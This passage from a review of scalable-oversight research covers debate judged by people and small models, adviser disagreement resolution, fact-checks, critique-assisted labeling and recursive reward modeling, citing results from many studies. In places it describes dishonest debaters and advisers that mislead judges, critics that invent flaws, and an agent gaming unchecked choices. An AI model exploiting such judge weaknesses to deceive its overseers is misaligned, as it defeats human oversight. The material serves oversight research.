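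The main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants, who read a debate and judged it alone. Before the debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so answering twice does not by itself explain the gain.

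Participants started with an accuracy of 41.3%, worse than a coin toss, because the false statement on each sub-topic fitted the false belief about the general topic. They had first said what they believed about the general topic, for instance whether anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly at the speed of sound. A person who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will find it hard to believe the true statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement, that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest, sounds more likely.

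Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to hold the true general belief and half the false one, so that they could observe debate both correcting and misleading people. The answers were already fairly even, and where they were not, a script randomly removed responses from the larger group. Of the 92 judges, 47 held the true belief, and their accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Accuracy among the 45 who held the false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

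The human baseline therefore depends on this sample's mix of beliefs. If four in five judges had held the true belief, and judges with each belief had behaved as they did here, accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The 92 judges also seem to have started low by chance. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so a gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16.

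People who judged debates were somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. At 85 or more, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of verdicts had confidence that high. A developer could get better labels by discarding hesitant verdicts, but would lose most of the data. The same filter would be risky with consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy did not improve.

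### What happened to the small models

The eight model judges knew more about the topics than people did. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not tried to give them a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
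| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss are statistically significant, but all three small open models lost about ten points or more. Gemma did slightly worse than chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly by itself. This is the clearest harmful failure so far, and it happened even though the debaters were strong.

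Much of the damage came from the order of the arguments. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the true side first and once with it second. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models sided with whoever came first in about 70% of cases. A judge that always did so would be right exactly half the time, regardless of what the debaters said or what it already knew. With the true side first, Llama did better than it had alone, but Gemma still fell short of its unaided 72.3%. Showing each debate in both orders reveals the bias, but averaging the two results does not recover what the judge knew beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

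Gemma's confidence gave no warning. It stayed between 93.5 and 99.9 in every condition, even where accuracy collapsed.

Because models already knew many of the answers, Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give them true or false general beliefs, which made their starting accuracy more like people's. The results varied widely between models. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 44.7% to 13.5%. The prompts asked a judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if it met strong enough reasons, so some of the variation may come from how each model reconciled the two instructions rather than how well it weighed arguments.

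Several weak judges might make up for each other's errors. When people who had read the same debate were sorted into 72 groups of three, the majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Talking in a chat room did not make people more accurate, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of the loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

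*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that discussion among small judges lowered accuracy in every set-up tested. The judges criticised each other's verdicts rather than hearing from outside debaters, so the finding is more relevant to panels of weak judges than to debate itself.

### Letting the advisers settle it

If a weak judge cannot settle a dispute, the advisers could try to resolve it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose having two advisers look for the source of their disagreement. After each exchange, an adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge gives a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither side could concede.

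From three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions, the researchers kept only the 620 that exactly one of the two advisers answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 19.6% of the time on average when working alone. Debate raised this to 49.2%, and disagreement resolution to 62.1%.

Most of debate's 30-point gain came from narrowing the judge's options. The unaided judge had to choose from all the answers, whereas the advisers reduced the choice to two, one of them right. A coin toss between those two would score 50%, and on average the judge did no better after a debate. It did better, at 57.0%, when it read both advisers' arguments without any exchange between them. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, GPT-4o-mini was right after only about a third of debates.

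Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers and GPT-4 added as a judge. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger tiers. They attribute this to stronger judges being able to extract useful information from a conflict, which weak judges cannot do.

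The ranking behind these figures is fragile. It orders judges by their unaided score on each dataset, and on one dataset of 126 questions, GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma-3-4B by just two questions. Yet on that dataset GPT-4o-mini was right after 63.9% of debates and Gemma after 50.0%. How well a judge answers questions unaided is evidently a poor guide to how well it judges debates about them.

The paper also includes a theorem that, for a weak enough judge, disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate, provided both advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The theorem assumes that a judge with no ability picks at random between two competing answers. Debate always leaves the judge with two answers, so debate's accuracy falls towards one half as the judge gets weaker. Disagreement resolution can do better because the advisers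 may agree before the judge has to choose.

The proof measures calibration by the Brier score, β, which is the average squared difference between the probability an adviser gives and the outcome (1 or 0). It shows that both advisers finish with the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, which is more than one half only if β is below 0.0625. In the experiments, β was between 0.068 and 0.135 when an adviser ended a turn with the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it ended with the wrong one. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that these advisers will both be right even half the time, and the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy.

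A second theorem shows that no scheme with two advisers is guaranteed to help, or even to do no harm, unless at least one of them is more capable than the judge. In the proof, two advisers guess, agreeing on whichever answer one of them happened to pick. A judge that follows them is right half the time, so it does worse than it would alone if its own verdicts are right more than half the time.

The judges in the experiments did accept the answers that the advisers agreed on. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers agreed on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605. This is why the judge's weakness hardly matters under disagreement resolution, but it also means the judge provides almost no check. More than a third of the final answers were wrong, nearly all because the advisers had agreed on the wrong one. Following the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given 64.6%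 accuracy, slightly more than the procedure achieved.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, but acknowledge that a dishonest adviser would threaten both methods. In a debate, the honest side keeps arguing until the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser that persuades its partner has in effect persuaded the judge too. This is a serious limitation, since oversight schemes exist partly because developers cannot take a model's honesty for granted.

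### A few fact-checks can make things worse

Another way to support a weak judge is to let it check some of the debaters' claims. An experiment from April 2026 tried this with debates about three fictional continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a continent and then debated a question about it, one arguing honestly and the other for a wrong answer. The judge, which had not read the description, was either the same model or a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It could ask a separate model whether the description supported a particular claim, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except in the last row, which had only 39.

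| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 8B judge | Dishonest wins, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| 20 | – | 0.0% |

With either judge, the dishonest side won 24 more debates when there were two checks than when there were none. The larger judge recovered with more checks, but the smaller one still did worse with five checks than with none.

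The two judges mostly erred in different ways. In about 60% of the debates that the larger judge got wrong because of checking, the checker had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checker replied "no", and the judge held this against the honest side. A better checker would prevent such errors.

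In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the checker confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the argument was sound. This problem is harder to fix because choosing what to check takes some of the skill that the checks were supposed to replace.

The harm is relative to debate without fact-checks. The experiment had no unaided judge, so it cannot show whether any of these results fell below plain feedback. That seems unlikely, because even the worst result in the table corresponds to 74% correct verdicts, and an unaided judge who knows nothing about an invented continent can only go by how plausible the two answers sound.

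### More willing to accept, or less able to tell?

An irrelevant truth can persuade a judge because it makes the answer sound well supported. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much plausibility alone can sway a judge. Each of 14 models saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. They then added an explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else. This is closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody argued the other side.

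On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and 29.7% with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments, based on 41 rhetorical techniques, were no more effective at persuading them than ordinary ones. Rejection rates fell most for small and mid-sized open models, by about 20 points on average. InternVL3.5-8B's rate fell from 41.7% to 10.4%. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

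These figures could mean that explanations made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or that they made judges more willing to accept any answer, since the judges also rejected fewer right answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%). Cai and colleagues separated the two possibilities with signal detection theory, which describes a judge by two numbers. Discriminability is how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer. Let W be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Discriminability is z(W) − z(R), and the criterion is half of z(W) + z(R).

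Calculated from the average rates, discriminability barely changes, from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with one. The criterion drops from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judge accepts answers much more readily. When the researchers calculated both measures separately for each judge, the criterion also fell, by 0.39 on average, and discriminability again showed no clear average change.

A more lenient judge accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. Slightly more than half were wrong in this study, so the two effects nearly cancelled and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. With the same acceptance rates, accuracy would rise from 73% to 82% if only 10% of the answers were wrong, but fall from 49% to 41% if 80% were wrong. The same judge and explanations can therefore help or hurt overall, and the result is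 worst where the model under review makes the most mistakes.

In principle, leniency is easier to correct than an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a developer could require more before accepting an answer. But Cai and colleagues found that warning the judges, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

Debate should offset the pull of a plausible explanation, because each answer comes with its own and the judge has to pick one. If both are equally plausible, the judge should be left to decide on the evidence. But the small models in Carro and colleagues' study tended to accept whichever explanation they read first, which suggests that debate can fail in a different way.

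### Are small models a fair stand-in for people?

Researchers use small models as judges because they are cheap and can give thousands of verdicts, and many hope the results will also hold for people. In some settings they do. Khan and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of both people and models by almost 30 points when the judge had not read the story being debated. But when Carro and colleagues showed both kinds of judge the same kind of factual debate, people improved and the small models got worse.

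One difference is that the model judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, while the human judges mostly had not seen them before. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to change an existing belief. This may explain why most of the larger models gained little, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, since a judge with nothing to learn from the debate could have kept its original answers.

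Training may account for more of the gap. People have listened to arguments all their lives, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly. They propose training judges on debates. Six worked examples in the prompt did not help their judges, so a remedy would probably require more than prompting.

People and small models also don't fall on a single scale of weakness. Carro and colleagues presume that debaters outmatched their judges most when the judges were people, yet debate still helped them. Among models, the ranking changes with the task. In *SLMJURY*, small models were good at marking answers when given the correct answer, which a judge in an oversight scheme does not have. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.55% of the time on this task, the best result of the 16 judges, but it came ninth at rating the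 quality of conversations.

A small model's failure as a judge is therefore weak evidence that people would fail on the same debates. But it matters directly when developers use a model as the judge, as many do in training. The evidence from people is also limited, because Carro and colleagues asked about single facts, with no program to trace or proof to check. Their participants' success is little evidence of how people would cope with a long technical argument.

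## Do critiques from a weak model help or mislead the people who label?

Labelers most need help judging long technical work, such as a program, and critique-assisted labeling is a simpler way to help them than debate. A critic lists an answer's flaws, a person reads the list and rates the answer, and a reward model learns from the ratings, as it does under plain feedback. The critic may be a separate model or a copy of the one that wrote the answer. Nobody defends the answer, so the labeler alone decides whether each criticism is sound. The lack of a defense may matter little, since Elasky and colleagues found that most of debate's gain came from a critic's opening statement.

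### Missed flaws and invented flaws

When a weak critic misses a real flaw, the labeler is about as likely to find it as they would be without a critic, as long as they search just as hard. But a labeler who takes a short list of complaints as a sign that the rest of the answer is sound may overlook a flaw they would have found alone.

A weak critic can also report a flaw that does not exist, and a labeler who believes it marks down a good answer. The harm depends on how many answers are good. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and that a labeler working alone catches half of those and never marks down a good one. That labeler rates 90 answers correctly. A critic then points out five of the ten flaws the labeler missed, and the labeler accepts all five. But the critic also reports nonexistent flaws in 16 of the 80 good answers. If the labeler believes four of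 these false reports, 91 ratings are correct, a gain of one. If the labeler believes eight, only 87 are correct, which is worse than working without the critic. As the model in training improves, there are fewer real flaws for the critic to find and more good answers that could be wrongly marked down.

### Critiques from larger and smaller models

In 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compared critiques from five models of different capability. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers judged the larger models' critiques helpful more often, even when each model criticised its own summaries and the larger models' summaries had fewer flaws. The researchers also had the models revise their summaries using their own critiques. This improved the large models' summaries but had little or no effect on the small models' summaries.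 When the models could not keep the original summary, the small models did exceptionally badly.

Only the best model served as critic in the experiment with labelers. It offered eight critiques of each summary, each with a score for how helpful that critique was likely to be. Labelers could copy any of the critiques into their review. Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that another person had written to be misleading, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help.

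The writers of the misleading summaries also checked whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those from labelers with assistance and 73% of those from labelers without it. Because assisted labelers reported more flaws in total, they also reported more false ones, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. These summaries all deserved a low rating anyway, so the experiment does not measure how often a false criticism would lower the rating of a good summary.

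Labelers may also have relied on the model's list. They copied about as many critiques from the model as they found in total when working alone. Since their total rose by only about half, they wrote about half as many of their own. This doesn't prove that they searched less, because they would probably have written many of the copied critiques themselves. But if they did search less, a model with a poor list would leave them worse off than working alone.

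An earlier trial by the same researchers came closer to measuring net benefit. Labelers chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared each choice with the consensus of five unaided labelers. Human-written critiques made the choices more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The test may have undervalued the critiques, because the consensus misses whatever most unaided labelers miss.

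A critic can also detect a flaw but fail to explain it. To measure this, the researchers drew two answers from a model and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model scored each answer directly for flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer and a person judged how serious the criticism was. For summaries, direct scoring led to better choices, and its advantage stayed about the same as the models grew. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, using critiques led to better choices, probably because a program with access to the correct answers checked the critiques. A labeler may therefore get less help from a critic than the critic–judge gap suggests, because the gap includes flaws that the critic can detect but not describe.

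Small models may not detect the flaws. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them analyse answers to mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions and then decide whether each was correct. Small and medium-sized models did about as well as random guessing on all three. The largest, PaLM-2-L, did clearly better on mathematics and general knowledge but reached only 54% on programming.

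Luo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing wrong answers that were likely to fool a model, and mostly questions that models were about as likely to get right as wrong. They also found that large models were generally good at criticising answers from smaller ones, which typically contain more obvious errors. But oversight often needs a critic that can find the errors of a model at least as capable as itself.

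*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a result much more favourable to weak critics. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts as a critic. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. This supports the idea that spotting an error takes less skill than avoiding one. But if most of the answers a critic sees are wrong, it can object to all of them and still agree with the stronger model most of the time.

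### CriticGPT and its false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of critics on practical work. The team at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to review code, mostly Python. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded their changes, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

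CriticGPT was better at finding inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. It caught substantially more of them, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT also caught substantially more than the contractors did, without special training as a critic. Larger models missed fewer bugs, but training as a critic had a greater effect than size. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT.

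Both models also reported many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. In a further experiment, contractors received review forms prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of unaided contractors. Experienced reviewers can therefore discard some of a critic's errors, but they also accept some that they would not have made alone.

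Developers can reduce the number of invented bugs at the cost of missing more real ones. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. A weaker critic gives the developer a worse trade-off between the two. When McAleese and colleagues applied the same search to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting made them very precise. They do not know which balance produces the best labels, because finding out would require a separate round of labelling and training for each setting.

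CriticGPT was also tested on ChatGPT training answers that a first labeler had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and part because they accepted some complaints just because they were shown them. In the other 76% of cases, the reviewers did not find that the critique justified a much lower rating, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

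These experiments measure the quality of reviews and do not compare the accuracy of final ratings with and without help. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases into the labels.

### A small critic that made the judge worse

In the clearest case of harm from a small critic, the judge is a reward model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) started with 5,000 conversations in which a person had marked the better of two replies. A critic wrote a short assessment of each reply, and the reward model learned to score a reply from the conversation, the reply and its critique. At test time, the same critic wrote critiques of new replies. The baseline, a reward model trained without critiques, represents plain feedback.

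The table shows how often the reward model scored the better reply higher, for three starting models and a selection of critics. "Chat" covers ordinary requests, "Chat Hard" trick questions where the worse reply looks attractive, "Safety" prompts that test when to refuse, and "Reasoning" code and mathematics. PandaLM is a separate set of instructions with human judgments.

| Reward model started from | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
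|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 20.1% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7% | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 20.6% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% | 42.1% |
| Command 35B | None | 24.9% | 69.3% | 60.0% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| Command 35B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 26.8% | 69.5% | 59.1% | 73.9% | 43.8% |
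| Command 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Command R 35B | None | 38.6% | 73.9% | 75.1% | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Command R 35B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 33.5% | 71.7% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 82.5% | 74.1% | 87.1% | 51.3% |

With the smallest reward model, critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, leaving all three scores below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised every score, including Reasoning by 20 points. The reward model and its training examples were the same in both cases, so the difference appears to be due to the quality of the critiques.

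The small critic also raised two scores, Chat and PandaLM, which had been far below 50%. Average accuracy on the first four sets still fell, from 53.2% to 44.6% if every test example counts equally, and from 49.7% to 47.0% if every set counts equally. Chat and Chat Hard moved towards 50%, as one would expect if the critiques were mostly noise. Noise does not explain why Safety fell to 39%, so the critiques must sometimes have pointed the reward model towards the worse reply.

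This reward model received the small critic's critiques throughout its training and could in principle have learned to ignore them, but it did not do so from 5,000 examples. The exact size of the drop may not be reliable, because training from LLaMA2-7B was sensitive to the learning rate, which Ye and colleagues tuned separately for each critic.

Given the same critic's critiques, the stronger reward model built on Command 35B improved slightly or moderately on four of five scores and lost a point on Safety. But all five scores fell for Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and its Reasoning score fell by 16 points. Even critiques from GPT-4 Turbo lowered four of Command R's five scores. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on so much preference data has less to gain from critiques. That explains why its scores might not rise, but not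 why they fell. The added text may have disturbed judgments that the model already made well.

### Has the result held for newer critics?

More recent experiments mostly have a model revise its answer after reading a critique instead, and measure whether the answer improves. Poor critiques can still do harm in this setup. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), critiques from RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, often made answers worse, while those from the CompassJudger-2 model improved the answers of every model in the comparison.

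But small models can become useful critics with training. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the same model that was harmful in Ye and colleagues' experiment. After training to write critiques that lead to better revisions, it outperformed LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which is ten times larger but did not have that training. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic that improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, although it helped smaller models more.

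*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports gains from a critic much weaker than the model it criticised. On problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weak model solved 40% on its first attempt and the strong model solved 71.7%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model solved 75%, a small gain equivalent to two more of the 60 problems. In another comparison, the researchers chose the worst critiques to give the strong model. It was then slightly less likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts than it was without critiques, but no less likely to solve one within fewer attempts.

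The 2024 warning therefore still applies to bad critiques, but not to every small critic. The newer results also provide little evidence about labels. A strong model revising its answer can check a criticism by solving the problem again, and may have been able to solve it all along, while labelers often need the critic because they can't solve the problem themselves.

### How people use advice that is sometimes wrong

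Assistance has a net benefit if it makes people more accurate than they are alone. A stricter test is whether the team is more accurate than both the person and the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. A team can therefore show a clear net benefit even though the developer would have got better labels by using the AI's verdicts directly.

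In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. They tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

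When the assistant is less accurate than the labeler, the two tests are the same, because the labeler is the better of the two. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging finding for weak assistants from Vaccaro and colleagues, that a human–AI team is more likely to beat both its members when people outperform the AI. But the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* show that this depends on what the assistant displays.

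Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It judged 60% of them correctly, while unaided people judged 69.3% correctly, so the assistant was weaker than the labelers it was helping.

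Different groups of people saw different parts of the assistant's output. Those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with about 71% for unaided people. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. These participants had read several warnings that the assistant's information could be misleading.

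People who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better, with 73.3% accuracy. They improved when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and were no less accurate when it was wrong. Another group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate. This prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit when the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the outputs.

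The researchers repeated the experiment after the same pool of people had gained practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were alone. It lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 27%, enough to take someone who would be right 75% of the time alone down to about 69%. The full output became harmful because the labelers had improved while the assistant had stayed the same.

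### Can labelers learn to discount a poor critic?

Experience with a poor assistant does not seem to change how people treat its later work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected an AI's readings of ten tables of emissions data. Whether the first three readings were accurate made no difference to how the annotators treated the next seven. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate and left fewer of the AI's errors uncorrected. Over half of the annotators did not answer the survey about attitudes to AI, and they performed about as well as those who liked AI more.

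The form of the advice also affects how readily people reject it. CriticGPT's reviewers often deleted its comments. But in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video segments never deleted a suggested segment. They accepted 24% unchanged and adjusted the rest, for example by moving a boundary or changing a label. Even a heavily edited suggestion may have influenced where they looked. Criticisms that reviewers can delete individually may be safer than a draft they have to build on.

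The best-supported remedy is to show labelers material they can check and leave out the critic's conclusion. Quotations avoided over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study, as did retrieved passages in an earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2023). For code, the equivalent might be an input that makes the program fail, which a labeler can run. However, supporting material doesn't always improve the result. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports that adding quotations to the critiques saved labelers a little under a minute per summary but didn't lead them to find more flaws.

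A developer can also ask labelers for a verdict before showing them the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less excessively on AI advice when they made an initial decision themselves. The first verdict also serves as unassisted feedback on the same answer.

Filtering the critiques would spare labelers some of this work, but it would also remove useful ones. Labelers in the 2022 experiments found an average of 1.31 flaws when given eight critiques per summary, 1.06 with four, and 0.74 with none. Filtering also requires telling good critiques from bad. Another model could do this by criticising the critiques, but a weak model may repeat the critic's mistakes.

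## Do a weak assistant's errors grow through recursive reward modeling?

A critic's mistake in critique-assisted labeling can make a rating wrong. Recursive reward modeling also uses the ratings to train the next assistant, so a mistake by the first assistant can affect every later model.

### From a table of results to a research paper

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Most people could not tell whether such a paper was sound, so the developers work up to it. With a simple bottom level added to the example, the training might go like this:

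1. Agent A1 learns to check whether the numbers in a table match the experiment's log. A person can do this unaided, so plain feedback is enough to train it.
2. Agent A2 learns to review whole papers. The person rates each review with help from A1, which lists the mismatched numbers that a good review should have caught.
3. Agent A3 learns to run the experiments and write the paper. The person reads A2's review and then rates the paper.

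Reviewing a paper takes less skill than writing an excellent one, so A2's job is easier than A3's, as the scheme requires, but it may still be too hard for a weak model.

The person does less of the checking at each level. They compare individual numbers for A1, look at a list of mismatches for A2, and may never open the log for A3. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more of the detail to the assistants as their trust grows. They compare the scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below. They write that such a company can take on problems too hard for any one person if every employee is very competent.

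The assistants' checks must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the choice of statistical test, A3 isn't penalized for picking whichever test gives the most impressive result. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for gaps in the list of checks, but a weak agent may miss those gaps too.

Some doubts about the scheme would remain even with strong assistants. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls it "a very open question" whether the resulting hierarchy would do what people want, even if reward modeling worked perfectly at each level.

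### Five checks that must all be right

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly errors can compound. Suppose a verdict is right only when all five of its sub-evaluations are right, and their errors are independent. If each sub-evaluation is right with probability p, the verdict is right with probability p⁵. If each sub-evaluation in turn depends on five smaller checks, each right with probability p, the verdict is right with probability p²⁵. The last column shows a different arrangement, in which five assistants answer the same question and the majority decides.

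| Accuracy of each part | 5 parts, all needed | 25 parts, all needed | 5 parts, majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 7% | 99% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.4% | 94% |

If an unaided judge is right 70% of the time, the scheme helps only if accuracy on each of the five parts is above 93.1%. With 25 parts, the threshold is 98.6%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time falls below both thresholds, so it makes the judge less accurate.

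Some errors may cancel. If the verdict is yes or no and each wrong part reverses it, two mistakes undo each other. Five parts that are each 80% accurate then give the right verdict 54% of the time instead of 33%. Accuracy falls only to about that of a coin toss, but each part must still be more than 91.6% accurate for the verdict to beat the 70% judge.

Spot checks help more if the person makes no mistakes on the small parts. If the assistant is 90% accurate on each part, checking any two of the five raises the verdict's accuracy from 59% to 73%. At 80% accuracy per part, the person has to check four of the five to get the verdict above 70%, which leaves only one part to the assistant.

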